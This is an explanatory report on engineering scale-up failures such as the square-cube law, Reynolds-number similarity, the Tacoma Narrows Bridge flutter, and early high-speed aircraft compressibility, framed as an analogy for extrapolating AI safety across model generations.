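# Engineering scale-up failures caused by new physical regimes, and what they suggest about extrapolating AI safety

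## Scale, similarity and what counts as a new regime

Much of engineering consists of scale-up, which means building a larger, faster, slimmer or more powerful version of a design that has already worked. Sometimes the new version fails because a physical effect that was too weak to notice in the earlier one has become dominant, as happened when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in the wind in 1940. Engineers who build ships, bridges, aircraft and chemical plants have asked when success at one scale justifies trust at the next. Researchers now ask the same about artificial intelligence, because developers soon replace each AI system with a more capable one, and much of what they know about keeping the new system safe comes from the old one.

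Three terms from AI will recur. A *model generation* is one trained AI model, or family of models, that replaces a less capable predecessor. *Alignment* is the property that an AI system pursues what its developers intend, and also the work of achieving this. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, and developers usually run it before release. The term "new regime" comes from physics, where it has a fairly exact meaning.

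### Why a larger copy is weaker

Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638) opens in the shipyard of Venice with a discussion of scale, which Fowler reproduces in *Galileo on Scaling*. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, says that among machines of the same proportions, "the larger the machine, the greater its weakness." He is answering Sagredo, another of the three speakers, who doubts what an old workman has told them. The workman said that a big vessel needs heavier bracing at its launch than a small one because it may otherwise break apart under its own weight. Sagredo thinks this is folklore. He argues that mechanics rests on geometry and that a triangle's properties don't change with its size, so a large machine should be as sturdy as a small one with the same proportions.

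If every length of a stone column is doubled, its volume, and so its weight, rises eightfold (2 × 2 × 2). The cross-section that carries the weight rises only fourfold (2 × 2), so each square centimetre at the base bears twice the load. This is the square-cube law, and it means that the load on each square centimetre grows in proportion to the column's height when the shape stays the same. If the original column's weight loads the stone at its base to a tenth of its crushing strength, a column of the same shape and stone ten times as tall will be at the limit.

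Beams obey a similar rule, which Galileo proves in the Second Day of *Two New Sciences* (University of Virginia, English text). He considers a rod that sticks straight out of a wall and asks when it snaps under its own weight. He shows that among rods of the same shape and material, only one size is exactly at the breaking point. Every larger rod breaks, and every smaller one can carry extra weight. He also works out how the proportions must change for a longer rod to hold. Its thickness has to grow with the square of its length, so a rod twice as long must be four times as thick. That is why he thought a giant would need either harder bones or monstrously thick ones.

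Simplicio, the third speaker, raises the whale, which he has heard is ten times as large as an elephant and yet holds together. Salviati replies that the water bears its weight. Sagredo adds that a giant fish pulled ashore would probably soon be crushed under its own mass, and Salviati is inclined to agree. The limit therefore depends on surroundings as well as size. Salviati also remarks that a large clock can keep better time than a small one, so bigger is not always worse.

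Galileo had once made Sagredo's mistake himself. *Galileo's Discovery of Scaling Laws* (Peterson, 2018) traces it to two lectures that the young Galileo gave to the Florentine Academy on the geography of Dante's Inferno. Some people had objected that the roof of Hell, about 400 miles thick on the plan he was defending, would fall in. Galileo replied that a vault spanning 30 *braccia* (a man is about three *braccia* tall) holds up well at a thickness of four, and might do so at one or less. He was right about small vaults, but Peterson estimates that the roof of Hell would be about 100,000 times larger. It would be weaker by the same factor and collapse at once. The lectures were well received, and within months Galileo was a professor at Pisa. The mistake is there in the lectures, but Peterson only infers from indirect clues that embarrassment over it drove Galileo to work out the theory.

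### Dimensionless numbers and why models mislead

Galileo compared two effects, weight and strength, whose ratio changes with size. Engineers express such comparisons as *dimensionless numbers*, ratios of competing effects in which the units cancel. The value indicates which effect dominates, and it is the same in metres or feet. It is also the same for a toy boat and a ship when the balance of effects is the same.

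The standard example comes from Osborne Reynolds, who in the 1880s sent a thread of dye down a tube of flowing water. In slow water the thread stayed straight. In faster water it broke into eddies. Alfredsson (2015), in *Reynolds at the dawn of fluid mechanics*, gives the combination of quantities that governs the change, now called the Reynolds number:

Re = (density × speed × pipe diameter) / viscosity

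The Reynolds number is the ratio of inertia, the tendency of moving fluid to keep moving, to viscosity, the internal friction that damps disturbances. Reynolds varied the speed, the diameter and the viscosity, and according to the Osborne Reynolds Day page, the flow stopped being smooth at roughly the same ratio each time. By a rough calculation, water moving at 10 centimetres a second through a pipe one centimetre wide has a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and flows smoothly. In a pipe ten centimetres wide, at the same speed, the number is about 10,000 and the flow will ordinarily be turbulent, so a friction formula that fitted the narrow pipe no longer fits.

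The same ratio explains how a small model can stand in for a large object at all. If one divides every speed in the equations of fluid motion by a reference speed, and every length by a reference length, the equations for simple cases take the form

acceleration = pressure term + (1/Re) × friction term

and the size of the object has dropped out, as Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Dynamic Similarity* shows. Two flows around bodies of the same shape, with the same Reynolds number, behave alike. This condition is *similarity*: a scale model behaves like the full-size object when the relevant dimensionless numbers are equal. Similarity is the best answer engineering has to the question of when a small success licenses a large one. Unfortunately it is very hard to get.

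Embry-Riddle's textbook gives the example of a light aircraft that cruises at 50 metres a second on wings 1.5 metres from front to back. Its Reynolds number is about 5 million, but a one-seventh scale model in a wind tunnel at the same airspeed reaches only 0.72 million. Blowing the air seven times as fast would match the Reynolds numbers, but 350 metres a second is about 1.1 times the speed of sound, and the real aircraft flies at less than a fifth of the speed of sound. The model would then no longer match the aircraft's Mach number, another dimensionless number, which is the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound. Tunnels can use compressed or very cold air to raise the Reynolds number without raising the speed, but this is very expensive. Otherwise engineers match the number they judge more important and accept an error in the other. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Similarity in Wind Tunnel Testing*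 (2002) treats Mach effects as small below about Mach 0.3, so only the Reynolds number needs matching for slow aircraft.

Similarity is harder to achieve in water. Surface waves depend on the Froude number, which compares inertia with gravity, and to keep it equal a 1:25 model must move at a fifth of the full-size speed. To keep the Reynolds number equal in the same fluid, the model must move at 25 times the full-size speed. These speeds differ by a factor of 125, so a model in the same fluid can match only one ratio of forces, and no ordinary liquid has a low enough viscosity to match both. Heller (2011), in *Scale effects in physical hydraulic engineering models*, concludes that an exact model would have to operate in a "miniature universe", with gravity, air pressure and the properties of the fluid all scaled down too.

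Every hydraulic model is therefore wrong about something, and Heller's review gives examples. The difference in size between a model and the original is a poor guide to where the model will fail. In his experiments on waves from landslides, two models that differed in size only by a factor of two drew in visibly different amounts of air, whereas a half-size model of a ten-metre river would predict the total flow quite well. The same model can also be right about one quantity and wrong about another. A 1:30 model of the spillway at Gebidem Dam in Switzerland had similar flow conditions to the real one but reproduced the mixing of air and water far less accurately.

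The direction of the error is more worrying, because small models usually underestimate waves, flow and the movement of sand. Friction and surface tension are relatively stronger in a small model and damp all three. A model can also be too strong. If it is built of the same material as the original, it is too stiff by the full scale factor, and Heller counts this among the causes of the breakwater failure at Sines, Portugal.

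### Regimes and the edge of the tested range

The full equations for a physical system contain a term for every effect included in the model, and people rarely solve them whole. *Learning dominant physical processes with data-driven balance models* (2020) observes that a subset of the terms often governs the behaviour, and offers a way to identify that subset. The method computes the size of each term at every point in a detailed simulation of a flow, then groups the points where the same terms balance one another. This divides the flow into regions, each with its own short equation. A later paper on the same family of methods, *Weak Dominant Balance for Robust Identification of Dynamically Consistent Fluid Flow Structure* (2026), points out that the older theory of boundary layers, the thin sheets of slowed fluid along a surface, already divides space in this way.

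A *regime* is a range of conditions in which the same few effects dominate a system's behaviour, so that one approximate theory holds and engineers can neglect the other effects. A *control parameter* is a quantity whose change moves the system from one regime to another. It is size for Galileo's beams and the Reynolds number for the flow in Reynolds's tube, which an experimenter can raise by using a wider pipe or a faster flow. It may be speed for an aircraft, slenderness for a bridge deck, or power for a nuclear reactor. This report counts all of these as "scale", so a bridge with a much thinner deck than its predecessors can be a scale-up even if it isn't longer.

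The *tested range* is the set of conditions under which people have tried a design or a model of it. It is best stated in dimensionless numbers, because length alone doesn't show whether a design is still within it. A ship ten times as long as its model can be within the tested range for wave drag, while an aircraft that has flown safely for years can leave its tested range in its first fast dive.

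Extrapolation beyond the tested range can be sound, and whether the tests already lie in the same regime as the target matters more than how far away the target is. Friction in a rough pipe is the textbook case. *Self-similarity and Reynolds number invariance in Froude modelling* (2016) explains that the friction factor, a dimensionless measure of the energy lost along the pipe, depends heavily on the Reynolds number while the flow is smooth or in transition, but not once it is fully turbulent. Small and large pipes of the same relative roughness then have the same friction factor, so an engineer who has tested in the turbulent range can extrapolate to much higher Reynolds numbers. Embry-Riddle's textbook makes a similar point with an illustration using two wind tunnels. A curve fitted to data taken above a Reynolds number of about 2 million gives satisfactory full-scale forces, while extrapolation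 from the tunnel with lower values is unsatisfactory.

New regimes can be pleasant, too. A fast boat eventually rises and skims over the water, and its drag falls significantly.

A theory can go wrong at the edge of its range when a term it leaves out grows faster than the terms it keeps. Suppose the load on a structure has a main term, which the designers calculate, and a second term, which they leave out because it is 1% as large. If the ratio of the second term to the main one grows with the square of the scale, then at *s* times the original scale it is 0.01 × *s*².

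| Scale | Neglected term as a share of the main term | True load compared with the calculated load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01 times |
| 2 | 4% | 1.04 times |
| 3 | 9% | 1.09 times |
| 5 | 25% | 1.25 times |
| 10 | 100% | 2 times |
| 20 | 400% | 5 times |

If the designers test up to scale 2 with instruments accurate to 5%, the theory passes every test. At scale 10, the neglected term equals the main one, and the structure bears twice the load they planned for. At scale 20, the term they treated as the main one is a fifth of the total.

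The initial 1% matters less than the power with which the term grows. If the ratio had grown in proportion to scale, the two terms would have been equal at 100 times the original size; if it had grown with the cube of scale, they would have been equal at between four and five times. A designer who knows that the term exists can quickly work this out by hand, but one who has only the test results up to scale 2 cannot, because a 4% discrepancy looks like noise. The table also shows no sharp boundary between regimes. Whether the old regime ends at scale 3 or scale 5 depends on how much error the designer can tolerate, and the Mach 0.3 rule for wind tunnels is a convention of this kind.

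### Three ways an extrapolation fails

*A small term grows.* The table and the square-cube law are examples. The effect is present at every scale and changes gradually, and careful enough measurement within the tested range would reveal it. Heat follows the same geometry as weight, because a vessel of chemicals produces heat throughout its volume and sheds it through its surface. This mismatch was a factor in the 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida. Of the three kinds of failure, this one gives the most warning to people who look for it.

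*A stability threshold is crossed.* The behaviour changes in kind at some value of the control parameter, and there may be no visible sign of this below that value. Suppose each swing of a structure is 0.99 times the size of the one before. After 500 swings, a disturbance has shrunk to less than 1% of its original size, and an observer would call the structure steady. If the factor rises by 2%, to 1.01, the disturbance grows to about 145 times its original size over 500 swings, unless something breaks or limits it first. Someone who records only how far the structure moves will learn almost nothing from tests below the threshold, but someone who measures how quickly the motion dies away can tell that the threshold is getting closer. Tacoma Narrows is mainly a failure of this kind.

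A threshold can also depend on how carefully a test is set up, as Reynolds's experiments with flow in tubes show. Thermopedia puts the usual critical Reynolds number for smooth pipes at about 2,000, but this is the lower limit. The upper limit depends strongly on conditions upstream, and Reynolds observed values between 11,800 and 14,300 when water entered through a carefully shaped bell mouth. In a calm enough apparatus, smooth flow can survive at six or seven times the number at which flow in an ordinary pipe may turn turbulent. A threshold measured accurately in a clean laboratory test can therefore be far too high for conditions outside the laboratory.

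*A process absent from the theory begins to matter.* The designers' equations then contain no term for it that could be extrapolated. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer at Duke University, gives an example in *Patterns of Failure*, a 2006 article in the magazine of the American Institute of Steel Construction. The designers of London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge with an unusually shallow profile, followed normal practice and allowed for the vertical force of people's steps, but not for their slight sideways push. When the bridge opened in 2000, the sideways force came to dominate its response, and the authorities closed it after three days. Refining the vertical calculation would not have helped. Petroski also mentions the welded Liberty ships of the Second World War, some of which broke apart in conditions that would not have threatened riveted ships. The new element in that case was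 the construction method, and size had little to do with it.

These kinds overlap. One could describe the sideways force on the Millennium Bridge as a small term that the designers ignored, and the swaying as an instability that set in once enough people were on the bridge. A process missing from one engineer's theory may also appear in another's textbook. The distinction is still useful because each kind is detected differently. More precise tests can reveal a growing term, and monitoring damping can reveal a threshold, but finding a missing process requires someone to think of it or to run the new design under its real conditions.

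## Tacoma Narrows: how wind made the deck's twisting grow

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge crossed an arm of Puget Sound in Washington State. It opened on 1 July 1940 and fell on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles an hour, although its designers had allowed for 120, according to Structure magazine. The steady force of a wind grows with the square of its speed, so this wind pushed with only about an eighth of the force they had planned for. The bridge was strong enough for that load, but it failed because the deck began to twist, which changed how the wind pushed on it.

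### A lighter and narrower deck

The first design, by the engineer Clark Eldridge, was conventional. It stiffened the deck with trusses (open lattices of steel) 25 feet deep and would have cost $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a New York consultant who had also worked on the Golden Gate Bridge, proposed replacing the trusses with plate girders (solid walls of steel) 8 feet deep. *November 7, 1940* (2016), in the American Physical Society's newsletter APS News, puts the cost of this version at $8 million. The finished bridge cost about $6.4 million, according to *Twin Views of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* (Fuller, Lang and Lang, 2000), a guide for physics teachers.

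Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, a method for calculating how a suspension bridge sags under load. A cable hangs in a curve set by the weight it carries. A lorry can make the deck sag only by pulling the cable into a different curve, which the weight already hanging from it resists, so one lorry hardly moves the deck of a long, heavy bridge. Designers who used the theory concluded that trusses added little stiffness and could be much shallower. Moisseiff and his colleague Frederick Lienhard applied similar reasoning to wind, which they expected to push the deck sideways but not up and down.

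The equations of deflection theory don't include the way a deck's movement changes the force of the wind on it, so the collapse did not refute the theory as an account of steady loads. Deep trusses also stiffen a deck against twisting, a benefit that calculations of sag under traffic leave out.

Tacoma Narrows came at the end of a long trend. Sean Brady, an engineer who investigates structural failures, describes how engineers gradually gave up the deep trusses and extra stays of nineteenth-century bridges, partly for appearance. The table compares the bridge with two other 1930s bridges and with its replacement, which opened in 1950. The ratios are the main span divided by the deck's width and by its depth.

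| Bridge | Main span (feet) | Deck width (feet) | Girder or truss depth (feet) | Span ÷ width | Span ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 | 39 | 8 | 72 | 350 |
| Bronx-Whitestone, 1939 | 2,300 | 74 | 11 | 31 | 209 |
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 4,200 | 90 | 25 | 47 | 168 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1950 | 2,800 | 60 | 33 | 47 | 85 |

The first Tacoma Narrows bridge left the tested range because its deck was so slender, not because its span was so long. The Golden Gate's span is 50% longer, and it still stands. The second Tacoma bridge has the same span as the first, because it reused the anchorages and tower foundations, and it has been stable. Besides making the deck less slender, its builders replaced the solid girders with open trusses and put wind grates in the deck, so the change in proportions may not be the only reason for its stability.

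Slenderness alone did not set the Tacoma bridge apart. Brady points out that the George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931, had a similar ratio of span to depth. But it was more than twice as wide for its length, and its deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, against less than 6,000 at Tacoma. A designer who looked only at depth could have cited it as a precedent. No earlier bridge of this length had a deck that was shallow, narrow and light all at once. The lightness fits poorly with Moisseiff's own argument, since in deflection theory much of the stiffness comes from the weight.

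### Four months of vertical waves

Workers noticed waves in the deck before they had finished building it and nicknamed the bridge "Galloping Gertie". The deck stayed level from side to side while it rose and fell along its length, with up to eight still points, or *nodes*, between the towers. In the most common motion, the whole span went up and down together eight times a minute, by as much as 2 feet from crest to trough. The largest waves Fuller and colleagues report measured about 5 feet, and drivers could see the car ahead disappear and reappear. People still used the bridge, and toll revenue exceeded the forecast.

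Stronger winds tended to produce faster patterns of waves in the deck, but not larger waves. The deck sometimes moved several feet in a wind of 3 or 4 miles an hour, and at other times stayed still in a wind of 35.

To reduce the waving, engineers fitted hydraulic buffers at the ends of the main span, but these soon stopped working. They also tied the side spans to 50-ton concrete blocks on land with cables, which calmed the side spans but not the main one. APS News reports that these cables soon snapped. Finally, they ran diagonal stays from the main cables to the girders at mid-span. The main span kept waving, but the stays were preventing it from twisting, a motion nobody had yet seen on the bridge.

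Before construction, engineers had tested a scale model only under static loads, as was standard practice. The Washington Toll Bridge Authority now brought in Frederick Burt Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to test moving models in a wind tunnel. His models occasionally twisted. He later told reporters that he and his colleagues had agreed that if the real bridge moved this way, "it would be the end of the bridge." He recommended curved shields to streamline the girders, and the authority approved them in early November. Engineers also planned to burn large holes through the girders, which later tests showed would have improved stability. The bridge fell before they could make either change.

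On the morning of 7 November, the wind reached 40 to 45 miles an hour. Fuller and colleagues call this the strongest wind the bridge had experienced, but APS News reports that the deck had been "surprisingly well-behaved" in 50-mile-an-hour winds in October. By 9:30 the main span was moving in eight or nine segments, 36 times a minute, with waves about 3 feet from crest to trough. Officials closed the bridge to traffic.

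At about ten o'clock the deck abruptly began to twist. The two halves of the span tilted in opposite directions, with a node in the middle, at 14 cycles a minute and later 12. The tilt quickly grew to about 35 degrees each way. Farquharson walked out along the centre line, which hardly moved, to look at the stays and to rescue a dog from an abandoned car. The dog bit him and stayed in the car, and it was the only casualty. At 11:02 a 600-foot section of roadway fell, and almost all the rest of the centre span followed about six minutes later (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015, *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, Physics Today).

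The usual video copies of the famous film show the deck twisting too fast. Olson and colleagues found that the copies play footage shot at 16 frames a second at 24 frames a second, so the deck appears to twist 18 times a minute instead of 12.

### How a steady wind feeds an oscillation

A steadily drawn bow makes a violin string vibrate at a rate set by the string's length, mass and tension. In a similar way, the wind at Tacoma made the deck twist more and more, even though it had no rhythm that matched the twisting.

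The simplest mathematical account comes from Billah and Scanlan, in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks* (1991). Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare that draw on their paper treat the bridge as a single quantity, the angle through which the deck has twisted. In words, the equation is

angular acceleration + *b* × (twisting velocity) + *ω*² × (angle) = *a* × (twisting velocity)

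The *ω*² term is the springiness that pulls the deck back towards level, and it sets the natural rate of twisting. The *b* term is structural damping, the friction in steel and joints that drains energy from any motion. The right-hand side is the wind, and the size of *a* depends on the wind's speed. The wind term and the damping term both multiply the same velocity, so they combine into (*b* − *a*) × velocity. The solution is an oscillation whose size changes over time *t* in proportion to

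*e*^(*kt*), where *k* = (*a* − *b*)/2

If *a* is smaller than *b*, then *k* is negative and any twist dies away, but if *a* is larger, each twist is bigger than the last. Engineers call the second case *negative damping* and the result *flutter*, an oscillation that grows because the structure's own motion makes the airflow push it further.

Past the threshold, the twisting can grow quickly. If each five-second twist were 5% larger than the one before (an invented figure), a tilt of one degree would reach 35 degrees in about 73 cycles, or six minutes. The equation doesn't predict where the growth ends, but at Tacoma it ended when the deck broke.

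Green and Unruh's *Tacoma Bridge Failure* (2006) describes a model by the engineer Allan Larsen that helps explain why the wind would push in proportion to the twisting velocity. Tacoma's deck was H-shaped in cross-section, with the roadway as the crossbar and the solid girders as the uprights. As the deck passes through level with its windward edge rising, a vortex forms above the roadway just behind the windward girder. The low pressure inside the vortex sucks that edge further up. The vortex then drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind's speed.

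Whether a vortex adds energy to the twisting depends on how long it takes to cross the deck. If it takes exactly the time of one full twist, it pulls with the motion half the time and against it the other half, so its net effect is zero. If it crosses faster, it adds more energy than it removes. In a 42-mile-an-hour wind, by a rough calculation, a vortex would have crossed the 39-foot deck in about two and a half seconds, half the time of one twist. It would have added energy throughout the crossing, lifting the windward edge while that edge was rising and reaching the leeward half just as the leeward edge began to rise.

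Green and Unruh show that this simplified picture fits measurements near the critical wind speed but not at much higher speeds, like those at the bridge that morning. They replace the single drifting vortex with a vortex plus a growing region of low pressure behind the windward girder, which pulls hardest early in the cycle, when the deck is turning fastest. Their model fits the measured damping over a much wider range of wind speeds. However, it has four adjustable parameters, and they chose the balance between its two parts after looking at their own computer simulations, so the good fit is weaker evidence. The film of the bridge provides some evidence too, since a few frames show dust from the crumbling roadway caught up in a large vortex moving across the deck.

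The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate the collapse, and their findings appeared as Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. In the months after the collapse, a Professor Dunn at the California Institute of Technology tested a model of a section of the deck in a wind tunnel for their report, setting it twisting and recording how the motion grew or faded. The damping changed from positive to negative at a critical wind speed, and above that speed it became more negative roughly in proportion to the wind speed.

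Larsen's model and the tunnel data put the threshold for twisting where wind speed × period ÷ deck width is between 3.6 and 4. For a 39-foot deck that takes five seconds to complete a twist, that means a wind of only 19 to 21 miles an hour. If this figure carries over to the full-size bridge, the deck had been in winds well above its threshold before November without twisting. Fuller and colleagues suggest that this was because the diagonal stays at mid-span, while they were tight, resisted the twisting pattern that later destroyed the bridge. The stays would also have shortened the period of that pattern, which raises the threshold. In either case, the bridge's safety in strong winds depended on a few stays that engineers had added to prevent a different problem.

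The damping of the deck's vertical waves increased as they grew, which limited their size, so for four months the motion was alarming but did not get worse. Each pattern of motion has its own damping, so even careful records of how the vertical waves died away would not have shown how close the twisting was to growing.

### Why resonance fails as an explanation

Many people learned at school that the bridge fell because of resonance, in which small pushes repeat in time with an object's natural swing. The New York Times gave this explanation two days after the collapse. It appeared again in 1962 in a caption in a widely used classroom film, and also in the popular physics textbooks by David Halliday and Robert Resnick.

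A steady wind can supply a rhythm, because air flowing past a blunt object sheds vortices from its two sides in turn. This happens even if the object is still, so these vortices are distinct from the ones that the twisting itself produces. Their frequency is

*f* = *S* × *U* / *D*

where *U* is the wind speed, *D* is the height of the object facing the wind, and *S* is the Strouhal number, a dimensionless number that depends on the object's shape. Structure magazine uses a value of 0.11 for Tacoma's deck. With girders 8 feet (2.44 metres) high and a wind of 42 miles an hour (18.8 metres a second),

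*f* = 0.11 × 18.8 / 2.44 ≈ 0.85 cycles a second

Published accounts usually give 1 cycle a second for the vortices. The difference doesn't matter here, because the deck was twisting at 0.2 cycles a second, and by either figure the vortices formed at least four times as often. They would have matched the twisting in a wind of about 10 miles an hour.

The resonance explanation also wrongly predicts that a stronger wind would calm the deck by pushing the vortices further out of step with it. Flutter grows faster as the wind rises, which matches the 1941 tunnel data. Bernard Feldman, a physicist, likewise found no peak in the twisting at any particular wind speed. In *What to Say About the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (2003), he complains that most introductory textbooks still treated the subject inadequately or misleadingly, twelve years after Billah and Scanlan's paper. *Vertical and torsional vibrations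 before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* cites a 2018 textbook edition among its examples of the resonance explanation.

Resonance may still help explain the harmless vertical waves, since vortices form more often in stronger winds, and stronger winds did favour the faster wave patterns. Even here, the simple formula is only a rough guide. Observers once recorded waves of 16 cycles a minute in a wind of 3 to 4 miles an hour, although the formula predicts that such waves need a wind of about 13 miles an hour.

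The 1941 investigators were partly responsible for the confusion. They thought resonance improbable, but they attributed the vertical motion to the "turbulent character of wind action" and saw no convincing evidence that aerodynamic instability had caused it. About the twisting they wrote only that, once started in a high wind, it tended to grow. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* summarizes their finding as "random action of turbulent wind", which sounds like buffeting by gusts. Yet their report also contained Dunn's damping test, the best evidence anyone had. In *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (2002), Robert Scanlan, an engineer who did much to found the modern study of bridge flutter, calls the report the most accurate review of the event and suspects that too few people read it.

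### What started the twisting

Negative damping explains why a twist would grow, but not why a deck that had only ever waved up and down switched to twisting within moments, in a wind that hardly changed. The mathematician Joseph McKenna has made this objection to Billah and Scanlan. He argues that they explain how small twists grow into large ones, whereas witnesses saw large vertical waves followed suddenly by large twists.

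Fuller and colleagues favour a mechanical trigger for the twisting. A steel collar at mid-span gripped the north cable, and diagonal stays ran from it to the deck. At about ten o'clock the collar came loose and began to slide back and forth about 42 inches along the cable. The cable on that side could then lengthen on one half of the span while it shortened on the other, as a twist with a node in the middle requires. The collar sawed through 500 of the cable's 6,308 wires, which is physical evidence that it slid. The evidence on timing is weaker, because photographs from 9:30 show the stays going slack in turn and Fuller and colleagues infer the rest.

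*Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (Arioli and Gazzola, 2015) argues that the deck could start twisting without any part breaking. Arioli and Gazzola modeled the bridge with no wind or damping, gave it a purely vertical wave, and calculated whether a tiny twist would stay tiny. It stayed tiny when the wave was small. Above a certain wave size, energy passed from the vertical motion into the twisting, because the tension in the cables links the two. For waves of the same height, the twisting grew faster when the wave had nine or ten segments than when it had five.

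Unlike the aerodynamic models, this explanation accounts for the sudden onset of the twisting and offers a reason why the bridge survived bigger waves in slower patterns before smaller, faster ones made it twist. At the threshold, the model's ninth pattern repeats every 1.59 seconds, or about 38 times a minute, which is very close to the rate observers measured that morning.

The amplitudes fit much less well. Arioli and Gazzola calculate thresholds of 3.3 to 4.6 metres from crest to trough for the eighth to tenth patterns, and say this agrees with the film and the 1941 report. But Fuller and colleagues report that the waves before the twisting were about 3 feet (0.9 metres) high, and Green and Unruh give a similar figure. If those measurements are right, the waves were several times too small to set off the instability.

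Green and Unruh had already raised a more general objection in reply to earlier work by McKenna. All suspension bridges have the nonlinear behaviour that these models rely on, so the models need to explain why other bridges stay stable in stronger winds. Arioli and Gazzola don't answer this, because they ran their calculations only with Tacoma's dimensions. Their model also leaves out wind and damping, so it can't explain how the deck kept twisting for an hour. They say the next step is to add the wind's effect after the twisting starts.

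Green and Unruh mostly explain how the twist grew, while Arioli and Gazzola mostly explain how it started, so both could be partly right. Olson and colleagues favor the aerodynamic explanation of the growth, in which the amplification increases with wind speed and large vortices above and below the deck play a key part. The slipping collar has better support as the trigger than the structural instability does, because it left marks on the cable. For the question of scale, the trigger matters less than the growth, because a stable deck would have damped out a twist from any source.

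### What engineers could have known

Wind had wrecked suspension bridges before. Fuller and colleagues list ten that collapsed between 1818 and 1889 from wind or other oscillating forces, starting with a 260-foot span at Dryburgh in Scotland and ending with a 1,260-foot span at Niagara. At least one of them, the Brighton Chain Pier in England, visibly twisted when it failed in 1836. An observer named Reid sketched it, and Berchio, Ferrero and Gazzola (2015), in *Structural instability of nonlinear plates modelling suspension bridges*, compare his drawing with a photograph of Tacoma and judge that both show the same instability.

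Engineers of the time learned from these losses. John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge with a heavy deck, stiffening trusses and extra stays to keep it steady. This worked so well that his successors stopped worrying about wind, and after a few decades they were leaving out the features that had kept his bridge steady. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, published a survey of the old failures, in which he wrote that the difficulties were not new and "had simply been forgotten."

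There were also more recent warnings before Tacoma Narrows. Brady, drawing on a 1977 study of bridge failures by Sibly and Walker, mentions small undulations on the Golden Gate Bridge and potentially destructive oscillations on the Thousand Islands Bridge. But those bridges stayed up, so a designer at the time could have taken them as proof that some movement was harmless.

The Golden Gate Bridge was probably less secure than its record suggested, even though its proportions were well within those that engineers trusted. *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* (2013) credits its thick girder as the main reason it never twisted. But Scanlan reports that a model section of its deck showed strong twisting instability in wind tunnel tests in the 1950s, as Tacoma's did. The bridge's owners added bracing in about 1955, and Scanlan still considered its stability only marginally acceptable in 2002.

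Aeronautical engineers, meanwhile, had been studying flutter for years. Wings and tails had fluttered on First World War aircraft, and British and German researchers published theories of it in the 1920s. By the mid-1930s Theodore Theodorsen in the United States had developed a detailed theory of flutter in thin wings. In 1932 Jacob Den Hartog had explained why ice-coated power lines, which like bridge decks are not wings, "gallop" in a steady wind.

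Moisseiff probably could not have looked up the answer, because the equations for wings don't hold for a bridge deck like Tacoma's. Air flows smoothly around a thin wing but breaks away from the edges of a blunt deck. Friedrich Bleich, a professor at Columbia, applied Theodorsen's wing theory to Tacoma in 1948, which Scanlan considers a clear mistake. Reliable calculations for bridge decks came only around 1971, when Scanlan and his student John Tomko worked out how to measure the wind forces on a moving model and put them into the equations.

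A review published by the Standards Council of Canada quotes Othmar Ammann, a leading bridge designer and one of the three federal investigators, as saying that structures in "new fields of magnitude" bring problems for which neither theory nor experience gives adequate guidance. He thought engineers must then rely on judgment and accept some failures as part of progress.

Ammann was right about the theory, since nobody in 1938 could have calculated the wind speed at which this deck would flutter. But he was too generous about experience, given the old failures on Finch's list. A designer who remembered them could have checked a new deck without a theory, because a moving model in a wind tunnel could reveal the twisting, as Farquharson's did in 1940. Suitable tunnels were scarce, partly because the military needed them and partly because a bridge test required a large tunnel with slow, steady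 wind. Still, engineers arranged such tests within months after the deck started to move.

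## High-speed aircraft: what changed near the speed of sound

Nobody tested a moving model of the Tacoma Narrows deck until the real one was already oscillating. Aircraft designers of the same period routinely tested models in wind tunnels and could read published measurements of how wings behave near the speed of sound. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, chief research engineer at Lockheed, discussed the danger of approaching that speed in his proposal for a new fighter, the P-38 Lightning. Even so, in 1941 the P-38 began to go into dives that its pilots could not pull out of, and nobody at Lockheed could explain why.

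### Why designers could ignore compression

An aircraft's *Mach number* is the ratio of its speed to the speed of sound, which is lower in colder air. A 1948 magazine article, reproduced in the historian John D. Anderson's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier*, gives the speed of sound as 761 miles an hour at sea level and 663 above 40,000 feet, where the air is colder. An aircraft flying at 500 miles an hour is therefore at Mach 0.66 near the ground but Mach 0.75 high up, so a pilot can enter a new regime just by climbing.

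Sound is a pressure wave, and the pressure changes that move air out of a wing's way travel at the same speed. Well below the speed of sound, these changes travel far ahead of the wing, and the air flows around it with very little compression. Anderson's chapter in NASA's *A Wartime Necessity*, a history of wartime aeronautical research, says that air density changes by no more than about 5% at speeds up to 350 miles an hour, and few aircraft flew faster than that before the Second World War. This figure looks somewhat low, because the standard formula gives a 5% increase at about 230 miles an hour at sea level, and 11% at 350, for air that comes to rest against an aircraft's nose. Even so, designers got good answers by treating air as *incompressible*, as if its density never changed.

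At higher speeds they could at first correct for the error. In 1927 the British aerodynamicist Herman Glauert published a rule that Ludwig Prandtl had already derived in Germany. It applies to the *lift coefficient*, which is the lift divided by the wing's area and by the pressure of the oncoming air, so that the ordinary increase of lift with speed drops out. The rule multiplies the low-speed lift coefficient by the Prandtl-Glauert factor,

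1 / √(1 − *M*²)

where *M* is the Mach number.

| Mach number | Increase in air density at the nose | Prandtl-Glauert factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 19% | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 35% | 1.67 |

A designer can reasonably neglect a 5% correction at Mach 0.3, but not a 67% correction at Mach 0.8. Up to a point, the correction grows with speed and the formula accounts for it.

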